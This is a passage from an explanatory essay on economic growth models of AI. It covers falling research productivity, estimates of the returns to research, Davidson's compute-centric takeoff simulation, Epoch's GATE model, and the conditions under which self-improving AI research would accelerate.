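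The reply that would change the forecast most is that automation may speed up. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, accepts much of the model but predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter, since people would no longer be the scarce input. The post notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. Its evidence is mostly about cognitive tasks, such as measurements by the research group METR of how long a task AI can complete, and it assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still be rewiring old buildings and caring for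 confused patients at night.

This reply requires much faster automation than in the past. By the formula for u, with σ at 0.3 and plenty of machines, output per worker grows by 30% a year if machines take over about 17% of people's remaining tasks each year, which is ten times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds, in a model with several research sectors, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

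## Measurements of falling research productivity

Jones and Tonetti set β at 3 in their forecast, which means that each doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to an eighth. That is close to the 3.1 that Bloom, Charles Jones (the same Jones) and colleagues measured for the United States in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared research effort with results across the whole economy and in fields from computer chips to cotton, and reported that ideas were getting harder to find "everywhere we look". Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, counts this among the most influential papers of the last decade on the economics of innovation. People on both sides of the debate over whether AI will accelerate growth cite it.

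### Counting ideas and researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues use TFP growth as the growth rate of technology. To estimate the number of researchers, they divide US investment in "intellectual property products", a national accounts category that covers software and films as well as R&D, by the average income of men with a college degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although much of the money paid for equipment.

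An essay published by the OECD warns that readers often mistake a constant effective number of researchers for a constant budget. The budget has to rise with wages to keep that number constant, so the same people can usually afford more equipment each year. Even so, US research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, as research effort rose 23-fold and TFP growth slowed. This is a decline of about 5.1% a year, which halves research productivity every 14 years.

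Chip technology is measured by the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which has doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The count includes the full research budgets of specialists such as Intel, but only a share of the budget of a conglomerate like IBM, based on how many of its patents concern semiconductors.

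US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research spending on most of these crops grew much faster. Cotton is a partial exception, because its research productivity rose if one counts research on pests and weeds as well as on the seed itself.

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count the new compounds that US regulators approve each year. Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while approvals showed little trend. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its starting level. The count gives a breakthrough and a marginal drug equal weight, and only two or three approvals a year become commercial successes. Bloom and colleagues therefore put more weight on deaths from particular diseases, where they also found declines in research productivity in most cases.

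They also studied individual firms, comparing sales growth with R&D spending. Among 469 listed US companies observed for three decades, only 12% became more productive at research. This test leaves out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank, and the result may partly reflect companies growing fast when young and slowing as they age. Census records, which include private firms, also showed a decline. Nintil, a blog on science and progress, mentions a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that used the same method and found declines among firms in China and Germany too.

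### Reading β and r off two growth rates

If λ is 1, research productivity equals δ·A^(−β). It therefore falls at β times the growth rate of A, which gives

β = (annual fall in research productivity) / (annual growth of A)

and r is 1/β. When A grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, so r is just the growth of technology divided by the growth of research effort.

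Chips have a high r. Their density has doubled every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of 0.2 and an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort has accompanied about five doublings of density.

Corn yields grew by just under 1.4% a year, while the productivity of research on corn seed fell by 9.9% a year. That gives a β of 7.2 and a low r of 0.14, so doubling research effort eventually raises yields by about 10%.

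| What improved | Annual fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| TFP of the US chip industry, 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Sales of listed US firms, three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| TFP of US agriculture, 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| TFP of the whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Corn yields, seed and crop-protection research, 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
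| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates in chips and in the whole economy, yet r is about 16 times higher for chips. A headline such as "it takes 18 times as many researchers" is therefore little help in estimating r unless you also know how much those researchers achieved.

The table also depends on what counts as a unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short blog note on an earlier draft, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research is vastly more productive than it was in 1971. But percentages are the right choice for the AI argument, because a feedback loop speeds up only if a doubling of technology brings in enough extra research effort to produce the next doubling.

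### Evidence for both sides

Falling research productivity is more obviously an argument against acceleration than for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* uses it against the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu. On this argument, if research has diminishing returns, AI researchers will face them as human researchers have, and most of the extra effort will go into keeping growth at its current rate.

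The same data are also used to argue the opposite. On this view, US growth held up for decades because the country kept adding researchers, so the supply of researchers limits growth, and AI could expand that supply enormously. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank that doubts the premise, concedes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a "country of more and more geniuses" is what the economy needs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that full automation could multiply the research workforce at an AI company a hundredfold within months or years. They say the US research population took seven decades to grow that much. Bloom's series shows only a 23-fold rise over a similar length of time, which would make the contrast even greater.

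Both arguments rest on the same equation. Suppose TFP is growing by 1% a year when AI permanently multiplies research effort by a hundred. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology improves by 58% in the first year. But each gain makes the next one harder, and after ten years growth has fallen to about 3% a year. After 32 years it is back at 1%, and technology is at 4.4 times its starting level, compared with about 1.4 times under steady 1% growth. Growth in the first decade is exceptionally fast by historical standards, but the total gain is small relative to the hundredfold increase in effort.

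Each doubling of the AI workforce produces r doublings of technology. At r = 0.32, technology improves by 25% each time the workforce doubles. If AI did all research and the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, TFP would grow by about 30% a year. But spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy for long.

For automated research to keep accelerating by itself, r must exceed 1 if the stock of chips is fixed, or about two thirds if the economy also buys more machines. The estimate for the whole economy is below both thresholds. The estimate for chip density is well above both, and Chan and colleagues cite central estimates above 1 for AI research. The economy-wide figure is therefore good evidence against a general takeoff from automated research alone, but weak evidence about AI progress.

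It is also weak evidence against explosive growth from machines that do everything, because an r of 0.05 is enough in that case. To sustain its objection, the Foundation would have to show that automation stops well short of machines doing everything.

High values of r need caution for a different reason. With r = 5, a hundredfold rise in research effort would eventually raise chip density by a factor of ten billion, which would require transistors far smaller than atoms. The β of 0.2 describes how chips improved between 1971 and 2014, and it can't hold for anywhere near that much further progress.

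### Slower growth without AI

The same numbers imply that growth will slow without AI. US research effort has grown by more than 4% a year since the 1930s. If it grew only as fast as a population growing by 0.5% a year, TFP would grow by 0.16% a year, assuming an r of 0.32.

In a 2022 paper, *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones extended this argument to declining populations. Birth rates in most rich countries are already below the level that keeps a population constant. If the whole world follows, the number of researchers eventually shrinks, and in the model living standards level off while the population dwindles, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet". Governments could avoid it by raising birth rates, but policies meant to raise them have a poor record.

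*Draft for comment*, a post on a forum about progress, argues that readers outside academic economics have misread the Bloom paper, and that stagnation does not follow just because ideas are getting harder to find. The second claim is correct within the model, because forecasting stagnation also requires a demographic assumption.

On that premise, AI could matter without causing explosive growth. To keep TFP growing by 1.4% a year at r = 0.32, research effort must rise by a little over 4% a year, doubling about every 16 years, and an AI workforce could supply that increase. Someone who rejects forecasts of 30% growth might therefore still expect AI to keep income per person growing at 2% a year rather than close to zero.

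### Wages and the quality of researchers

Any error in the wage series distorts the estimated number of researchers. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues consider one likely error, which is that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. The average wage then understates what it costs to hire a graduate of constant quality, and dividing by it overstates the growth of research effort. When they let the wage grow a percentage point faster each year, β for the whole economy fell from 3.1 to 2.5. Dividing by GDP per person instead gave 2.6. Either change raises r to about 0.4, which crosses none of the thresholds above. Direct counts of researchers, including those in other rich countries, also show a large fall in research productivity.

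Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the quality problem is bigger than this. The share of the US labour force doing research has tripled since the 1960s, mostly because many more people get degrees. If the most able people became researchers first, the newcomers must have lowered average ability.

Ekerdt and Wu infer research ability from pay because it can't be observed directly. Researchers who leave for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, while people who move into research earn more than the non-researchers they leave behind. This suggests that people on the border between research and other graduate work are weaker than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu combine such comparisons with the growing spread of graduate earnings to estimate that average ability in US research fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

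This decline should stop once the share of people in research stops rising, so it isn't evidence of a permanent feature of ideas. Excluding it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which adds half a percentage point a year in a simple version of the model. With a shrinking population, predicted long-run growth is still zero, because the adjustment only multiplies the growth rate.

Multiplying an r of 0.32 by 1.85 gives the earlier figure of about 0.6 for automated research, just under the threshold of two thirds. But a 49% fall over 57 years is only 1.2% a year, barely more than the wage adjustment Bloom and colleagues had already tried. Subtracting 1.2 points from the fall in their series gives an r of about 0.4. The size of the correction evidently depends on which count of researchers it starts from, and 0.6 looks more like the top of a range than a central estimate.

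### The burden of knowledge

In a 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu counted how often later patents cited those each inventor received in the first ten years of their career. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for grant year. Similarly, of two groups of Americans who became scientists and engineers, the younger had lower and more varied test scores than the older, while people in other jobs showed no such change.

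Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the patent figures. In 2009 Benjamin Jones argued that accumulated knowledge burdens later researchers. A physicist has to learn what earlier physicists found before adding to it, so each generation trains for longer, specialises more narrowly and relies on larger teams. Younger inventors could then be as clever as their predecessors and still achieve less in their first ten years.

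The implications for AI depend on how much of the decline each explanation accounts for. If research productivity fell because people take longer to reach the frontier, then part of the measured β reflects the time humans spend on education. An AI model learns the literature during training, and every copy starts out knowing it, so the model might face a much lower β than the economy's 3.1. If instead the easiest discoveries in each field have already been made, the model faces the same β as everyone else. I know of no measurement that separates the two explanations well enough to say what β an AI researcher would face.

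### Whether research effort explains growth at all

The disputes so far have been over the size of β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) raise a more basic difficulty in *Estimating Idea Production*. They first repeated the simple calculation for 1948 to 2014, when US TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, and got an r of 0.27. They then fitted a version of the idea production function that allows for random shocks and got an r of about 0.25, close to the first estimate.

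The two exponents behind it, λ and β, are harder to estimate separately. Technology and research effort both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, which makes 67 years of data about as informative for telling λ from β as three independent observations. The best estimate of β was 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5. The fit could not rule out a λ of zero at the usual standard of statistical significance, and a λ of zero would mean that research effort, as measured, has no effect on technology. Almost any series that climbed steadily after the war would probably have fitted about as well.

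Erdil and colleagues say that belief in the link between research and progress must rest on something other than these data, but they don't conclude that research is useless. Their point also strengthens earlier criticism by Alexey Guzey and others, who argued that the results, especially for chips, change under other reasonable measures of research.

Picking that measure is hard because research in one field often contributes to progress in another. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out whose research to count. They published the cases where they felt most confident that they had matched the research to the output. Spillovers still affect those cases, since chip makers benefit from physics research that no chip company funded. TFP is no more reliable as a measure of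 ideas. If some past growth came from putting talented people in better-suited jobs, as Jones believes, then ideas grew more slowly than TFP and r is lower than it looks.

The problem with λ matters in practice for AI. Suppose research effort rises a hundredfold and r is 0.32, as in the earlier example, but λ is 0.5 because researchers get in one another's way. Technology still ends up 4.4 times as advanced by the time growth returns to 1%, but this takes 58 years instead of 32, and technology improves by 10% in the first year instead of 58%. The data fit both paths equally well, though only the faster one looks like an explosion.

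Klüppel and Knott give the most extreme alternative estimates, which appear in *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion*, an article on the OECD's AI site. Using different measures of research productivity, they put φ between 1.02 and 1.24, which makes β slightly negative and means that ideas are getting easier to find. They attribute the decline in research productivity to a λ of −0.10, which means that extra researchers slow progress, and they think this happens because of the way companies organise R&D. Taken literally, this λ implies that a hundredfold increase in AI researchers would cut the growth rate of technology by more than a third. That is hard to believe as a law of research but more plausible as a description of badly run laboratories, and the article suggests several ways in which AI could make them worse.

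### Harder growth instead of harder ideas

Research spending leads to growth in two steps. Researchers come up with ideas, and firms then turn those ideas into output. Bloom and colleagues mostly compare research spending with growth, so a problem at either step appears in their results as a fall in research productivity.

Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) used more than four decades of records on research, patents and growth at US firms to study the link between research and patents separately from the link between patents and growth. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* reports that patents per researcher rose and that the relationship between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting fell.

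Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas because changes in the law can alter what is worth patenting, and a company can divide one invention among several applications. Fort and colleagues partly answered this objection by also looking at high-quality patents, where they found little sign of a general decline. This seems to conflict with Ekerdt and Wu's finding that newer inventors receive fewer citations, but both can be true if firms keep up their output of good patents by employing more inventors on each.

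If Fort and colleagues are right, the economy-wide r of 0.32 understates how productive research is and overstates how much it raises output. AI systems might produce ideas faster than Bloom's figures suggest, while output responded much less, because adding researchers wouldn't fix the cause of the slowdown. The Economic Innovation Group draws this conclusion about the country of geniuses. It applies less strongly to an AI company improving its own software, since the company can use a better algorithm the day it finds one.

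## The 2023 compute-centric simulation of AI takeoff

Davidson's 2023 simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, has one idea production function for chips and another for AI software, because improvements in either feed directly into AI research. The rest of the economy supplies the money. The model's estimate is about three years from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do them all.

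Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include any work that can be done remotely and the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. "Readily" means that employers would profit from using AI for the task and could rearrange the work within a year. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so 20% of tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought a 5% threshold was too low because one success, such as self-driving vehicles, might reach it, and 50% was too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

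### One turn of the loop

The model's central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, adjusted for the quality of the software:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If better algorithms let one operation do what took ten in 2020, each operation counts as ten. This puts all technical progress on a single scale, and the growth rates of the three factors can be added together.

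Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a training run of 10^32 FLOP produces AI that can do 20% of tasks, and a run of 10^36 FLOP produces AI that can do all of them. A task counts as automated only if there are also enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

Automation raises output through the task-based models that economists use for weak links. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each remaining task has twice as many workers, and output doubles even if AI only matches what people did before. If AI does unlimited amounts of its half, output rises eightfold. For an automated share x, the two limits are

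1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3

The exponent is 3, rather than 2 as in the earlier examples, because Davidson sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 2/3 instead of 1/2. Some tasks also need equipment that no amount of thinking can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the chips needed for experiments.

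Higher output pays for more chips and research. The model also includes a "wake up", the point when AI can do about 6% of tasks and investors and governments notice its value. Spending on chip research then grows by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and spending on software research by 25% instead of 20%. Total spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson took these rates from loose parallels such as munitions production in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20 to 45% a year. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* he called them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

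Research completes the loop by raising FLOP per dollar and software efficiency, at rates that depend on r. For chips, Davidson calculated r by dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending. This gave 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. He used 5.2, the figure for graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work) between 2006 and 2022.

The evidence for software was much thinner. Between 2012 and 2020, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test halved every 16 months, which is continuous growth of 52% a year. Research effort grew by about 20% a year, judging by counts of people publishing on computer vision. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, because researchers get quick feedback on an image test and would get much less on something nobody has built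 before. In the simulations he let r range from 0.8 to 5, which includes 1, the threshold for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

### The gap between 20% and 100%

The evidence that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation is also indirect. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. After using both, Davidson guessed that going from 20% to full automation would take two improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much effective compute.

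Comparisons with brains give a smaller gap. He estimated that a 10% larger human brain adds about five IQ points. A brain ten times as large would then add about 120 points, which would surely be enough to cover the gap. Training an AI model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation. But this comparison treats ability as a single scale. Calculators have long been better than everyone at arithmetic, and AI might likewise do a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the hardest ones.

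Automating only part of a job can be difficult, which shortens the gap further. A company that would have to redesign its work for AI to do half of it may wait until AI can do nearly all of it. Davidson's best guess for the gap was 10,000, and he considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

### From eight years to three

A simple calculation shows how the inputs fit together. Increasing the largest run's share of the world's chips covers one of the four factors of ten. Software, chip quality and spending on chips together cover about 0.4 of a factor of ten each year, so the other three take about eight years. The full simulation changes this estimate in several steps:

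| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, without AI speeding up research or output | 8 |
| Full model, without automation | 12 |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of the simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Automation cuts the time from twelve years to five. The further fall to three years comes from how the model handles uncertainty. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from Davidson's ranges, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can try their own inputs. Epoch AI redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. In many of the runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so by the time AI could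 do 20% of all tasks, it was already doing a much larger share of the research.

The next table gives the spread, assuming full automation arrives by 2100. The middle column uses a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The last column gives Davidson's own estimates after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Main simulations (years) | Lower training requirement (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
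|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The training requirement for full automation affects the length of takeoff more than any other input. The size of the gap comes second, followed by how much researchers get in one another's way (the λ of the idea production function) and the returns to software research. Davidson did not list the returns to chip research among the seven most important inputs.

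A lower training requirement makes takeoff faster as well as earlier. If full automation needs little more compute than today's largest runs, the gap can't be wide, and a company could cross much of it just by buying a larger share of the world's chips. But for a given training requirement, a wider gap brings full automation forward, because AI that can help with research arrives sooner. Raising the training requirement a millionfold, from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP, delays full automation only from 2038 to 2050, although Davidson also widened the gap in the case with the higher requirement.

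Davidson expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year. He assumed that doubling software efficiency would take 4 million researcher-years by then, a hundred times as many as when he wrote. If the chips that trained the AI could also run 100 million AI researchers, the doubling would take about two weeks, which he rounded up to a month. Waiting for experiments or long training runs could slow this down, but he still thought a year would probably be enough.

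### Objections and replies

Economists have reviewed the report, but Davidson raised most of the technical objections himself. One is that nobody knows how much compute full automation requires. He started from Cotra's comparisons with brains and evolution, and raised her median estimate tenfold because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. Rerunning the simulations with a much lower requirement shows how much the estimate matters, but not whether the approach itself is sound. The model assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with the methods of 2020. If full automation needs a new idea instead, effective compute doesn't measure how far away it is.

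Effective compute also treats different kinds of progress alike. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's description of its later model, points out that one algorithm may reduce the compute needed for familiar tasks while another makes new tasks possible. The same paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph showing that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs once they reach somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. If so, a run of 10^36 effective FLOP would need software at least 100,000 times as efficient as in 2020.

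Another objection is that AI may not improve smoothly. Davidson gave about a 6% chance of a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and he raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year accordingly. Board games are evidence for a slower takeoff, since programs took decades to get from beginner to champion at chess and Go. Davidson replied that investment grew more slowly then and that those programs didn't speed up their own development. He also noted that the range among professionals is much narrower than the range from beginner to champion. He regarded the question as unresolved, and the slow progress in these games is a good reason to take the longer takeoffs in his table seriously.

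The model also assumes that AI is used as soon as it is capable enough. Davidson argued that delays should be short where they matter most for AI progress, because AI companies and chip makers can use AI in their own research without persuading customers and with less regulation. He lengthened his estimates by about 30% to allow for these delays and for other work the model omits, such as gathering training data.

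That answer gives much less support to the model's output figures. In the median results, the doubling time of world output falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years at five years before and 2.4 years at two years before. The last figure is equivalent to growth of about 33% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth. Davidson said these rates were probably too high because the model omits the delays.

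Chips will eventually reach physical limits. Davidson didn't investigate how close they are, but the model lowers r towards zero as chips approach those limits. He added that the idea production function already makes each improvement harder than the last, and that a new kind of chip might improve faster than current ones. The fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3 suggests that progress was already getting harder. Most of the acceleration in his scenarios comes from software, so slower progress in chips would weaken his conclusion but not overturn it.

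### The model in late 2026

Investment has risen earlier than the model assumed. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, full automation arrives in 2044 after a five-year takeoff, which puts the wake-up in the 2030s. When he wrote, investment in AI chips and software was in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Epoch AI notes that by 2025, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone had commitments of $500 billion. The stock of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months, whereas total computing power in the model doubles about every 18 months just after the wake-up.

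Software has probably improved faster too. Davidson assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, but the studies cited in *GATE* put the doubling time at 9 to 16 months. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. His r of 1.25 is harder to judge, though newer central estimates are also above 1.

He was right about the value of letting AI systems think for longer. He expected that an AI system with a hundred times the thinking time could match one trained with ten times as much compute, and that this could bring full automation forward by about five years. Companies have since built models that work this way. All these developments suggest that automation will come sooner, so by the model's own logic its median date of 2043 now looks too late.

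The forecast of a three-year takeoff remains untested. Nobody has reliably measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, and Davidson acknowledged that he knew of no straightforward way to do so. Output growth is not a reliable measure of how close full automation is either, because companies may be slow to deploy AI. If they used AI as soon as they could, world growth of about 3% a year would suggest that full automation was still more than five years away, but with long delays in deployment it could be much closer.

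### Epoch's GATE model

Davidson called his model's treatment of investment "hacky" because he chose the growth rates himself. In Epoch's GATE model, an imaginary planner who knows the future sets investment. Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The model also caps computing at roughly what the most efficient chips of the present kind could do with 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth.

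GATE takes the idea of an effective-compute gap from Davidson, and its tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in Davidson's model. But it holds TFP constant, so AI never speeds up research outside chips and AI software. If AI did, growth would be hyperbolic under many assumptions, and the model's planner can't sensibly maximise consumption that becomes infinite. Growth in GATE comes mainly from automating labour, until the economy behaves like the AK model. Epoch AI says the gains take about a decade to arrive. It also warns that the model lets software without a body replace workers at every task, including physical ones.

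With GATE's default settings, the planner immediately invests about a fifth of world output in AI. Epoch AI estimated that the best level of investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the Stargate commitments. The planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and it is certain that AI will eventually do their work and wants that to happen sooner. Real investors are not certain of this, and they can't keep all the benefits of their research. GATE has optional settings for both problems, but Epoch AI reports that investment can still exceed a fifth of output when the planner doesn't know how much work AI can automate.

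The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted GATE's default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027. With growth still at about 3%, that forecast will almost certainly fail. The failure would mostly be evidence against the assumption of an all-knowing planner, because investment has been far below what the forecast requires. Epoch says GATE still needs calibrating against real data before its predictions will be realistic. Building it nevertheless persuaded some of Epoch's researchers that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought. Their change of view only weakly supports Davidson's results, because GATE borrows his gap and shares his assumption that enough compute will eventually automate everything.

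## Later models of AI research that improves itself

Davidson's 2023 simulation modeled chips, software, spending and output together. Much of the later work examines the narrower question of whether AI progress would accelerate if AI did the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for concentrating on software. AI systems are quickly getting better at software research, and a company can use improved software almost immediately, whereas better chips require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Fixing the stock of chips also removes most of the economy from the model, including wages, saving and output, and leaves little except the idea production function.

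### Why the threshold is r = 1

As the first section explained, progress accelerates if r is above 1 when AI does all the research and its workforce grows in proportion to A, here the efficiency of AI software. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the workforce R is C · A, and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), the doublings get shorter by a constant factor, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

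| β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.97 | After about 15 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | After about 20 months |

With r at 2, software becomes 64 times as efficient in the first 18 months, compared with eight times if each doubling keeps taking six months. With r at 1.05, the acceleration would be hard to notice for years. So we can infer little about the date of a singularity from knowing only that r is above 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate this with a range of values for r that reflects current uncertainty. Among the values above 1, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, but 7% of the waits are longer than ten years. They also let improvements arrive at random times and in random sizes, which widens the range of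 possible dates but does not change the threshold of 1 for r.

The constant C affects the speed of progress but not the threshold, and the speed can matter more. An r below 1 rules out runaway growth in this model but still allows a very large jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. If research effort rises a thousandfold, with λ = 1 and β = 2 so that r is only 0.5, growth starts a thousand times faster and then fades. It returns to its old rate only once A has risen a thousandfold. If A had been doubling every year, that rise would take about 17 months instead of ten years.

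For the same reason, a company that permanently moved half its AI workforce to safety research would only postpone the singularity. Li and colleagues calculate that the company could prevent it only if the share moved kept rising with A. If r is about 1.4, the share would have to reach 47% when A had risen tenfold and 85% when A had risen a thousandfold.

### Research sectors that feed one another

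Software research doesn't happen in isolation, and a model with one sector may miss feedback that runs through others. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson and colleagues, who include Korinek, build a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop: better chips run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips. There is also an economic loop, since better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the drag from diminishing returns. (They use "explosive" for growth that keeps accelerating, whatever its current rate, and not for growth above 30% a year.)

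With several sectors, a matrix replaces the single number r. Each entry is the number of doublings in one technology that eventually follow from a doubling in another. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a balanced set of improvements grows each time its effects pass through the sectors.

A simplified example with two sectors shows how this works. Say that r is 0.8 for software, which is too low for software to take off alone, and 5 for chips, close to the historical figure. AI does all the software research but only 5% of chip research, in the sense that doubling the AI workforce raises chip research effort by 0.05 doublings. Spending on chips is fixed. A doubling of either software efficiency or chip performance doubles the AI workforce, which leads to 0.8 doublings of software and 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings of chips:

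| Eventual doublings of | After one doubling of software | After one doubling of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chips | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each doubling of total effective computing power thus produces 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 further doublings. This sum is the largest eigenvalue in this example, and progress accelerates because it is just above 1. If AI did 3% of chip research instead of 5%, the sum would be 0.95 and progress would fade.

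The economic loop could close that gap. Suppose AI also does 10% of the work of producing goods, in the same sense, and a constant share of output is spent on chips. Each doubling of computing power then raises output by 0.1 doublings, which buys 0.1 doublings more chips, which raise output again. The repeated purchases multiply the effect by 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, which raises 0.95 to about 1.06, so the two loops together would be strong enough even though neither would be alone.

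In this example, automating another 1% of chip research adds 0.05 to the sum, while automating another 1% of software research adds only 0.008. If AI did the same share of the work in both sectors, the threshold would be 1/(0.8 + 5), or 17%.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, it reaches a singularity within six years. Their condition for acceleration deserves more trust than this date, because six years allows for only a few rounds of chip design, manufacturing and construction, and the historical returns to chip research can't continue indefinitely. The two-sector example also makes the optimistic assumption that one research task is a fairly good substitute for another. If weak links limited progress instead, so that the tasks AI couldn't do held back the rest, automating a fixed 5%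 of chip research would contribute less and less as AI became abundant, and automation would have to keep spreading. Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation preserves their result, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Acceleration without a singularity

These models all raise A to some power, so every accelerating path in them ends in a singularity. Ord's counterexample from the first section, dA/dt = A·log(A), accelerates without reaching a singularity. It could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. The result is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Ord concedes that this equation is a narrow case, since almost any extra difficulty in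 finding ideas or coordinating researchers would stop it from holding. He would have treated it as a footnote if he had not found a much more common way for the same kind of growth to arise.

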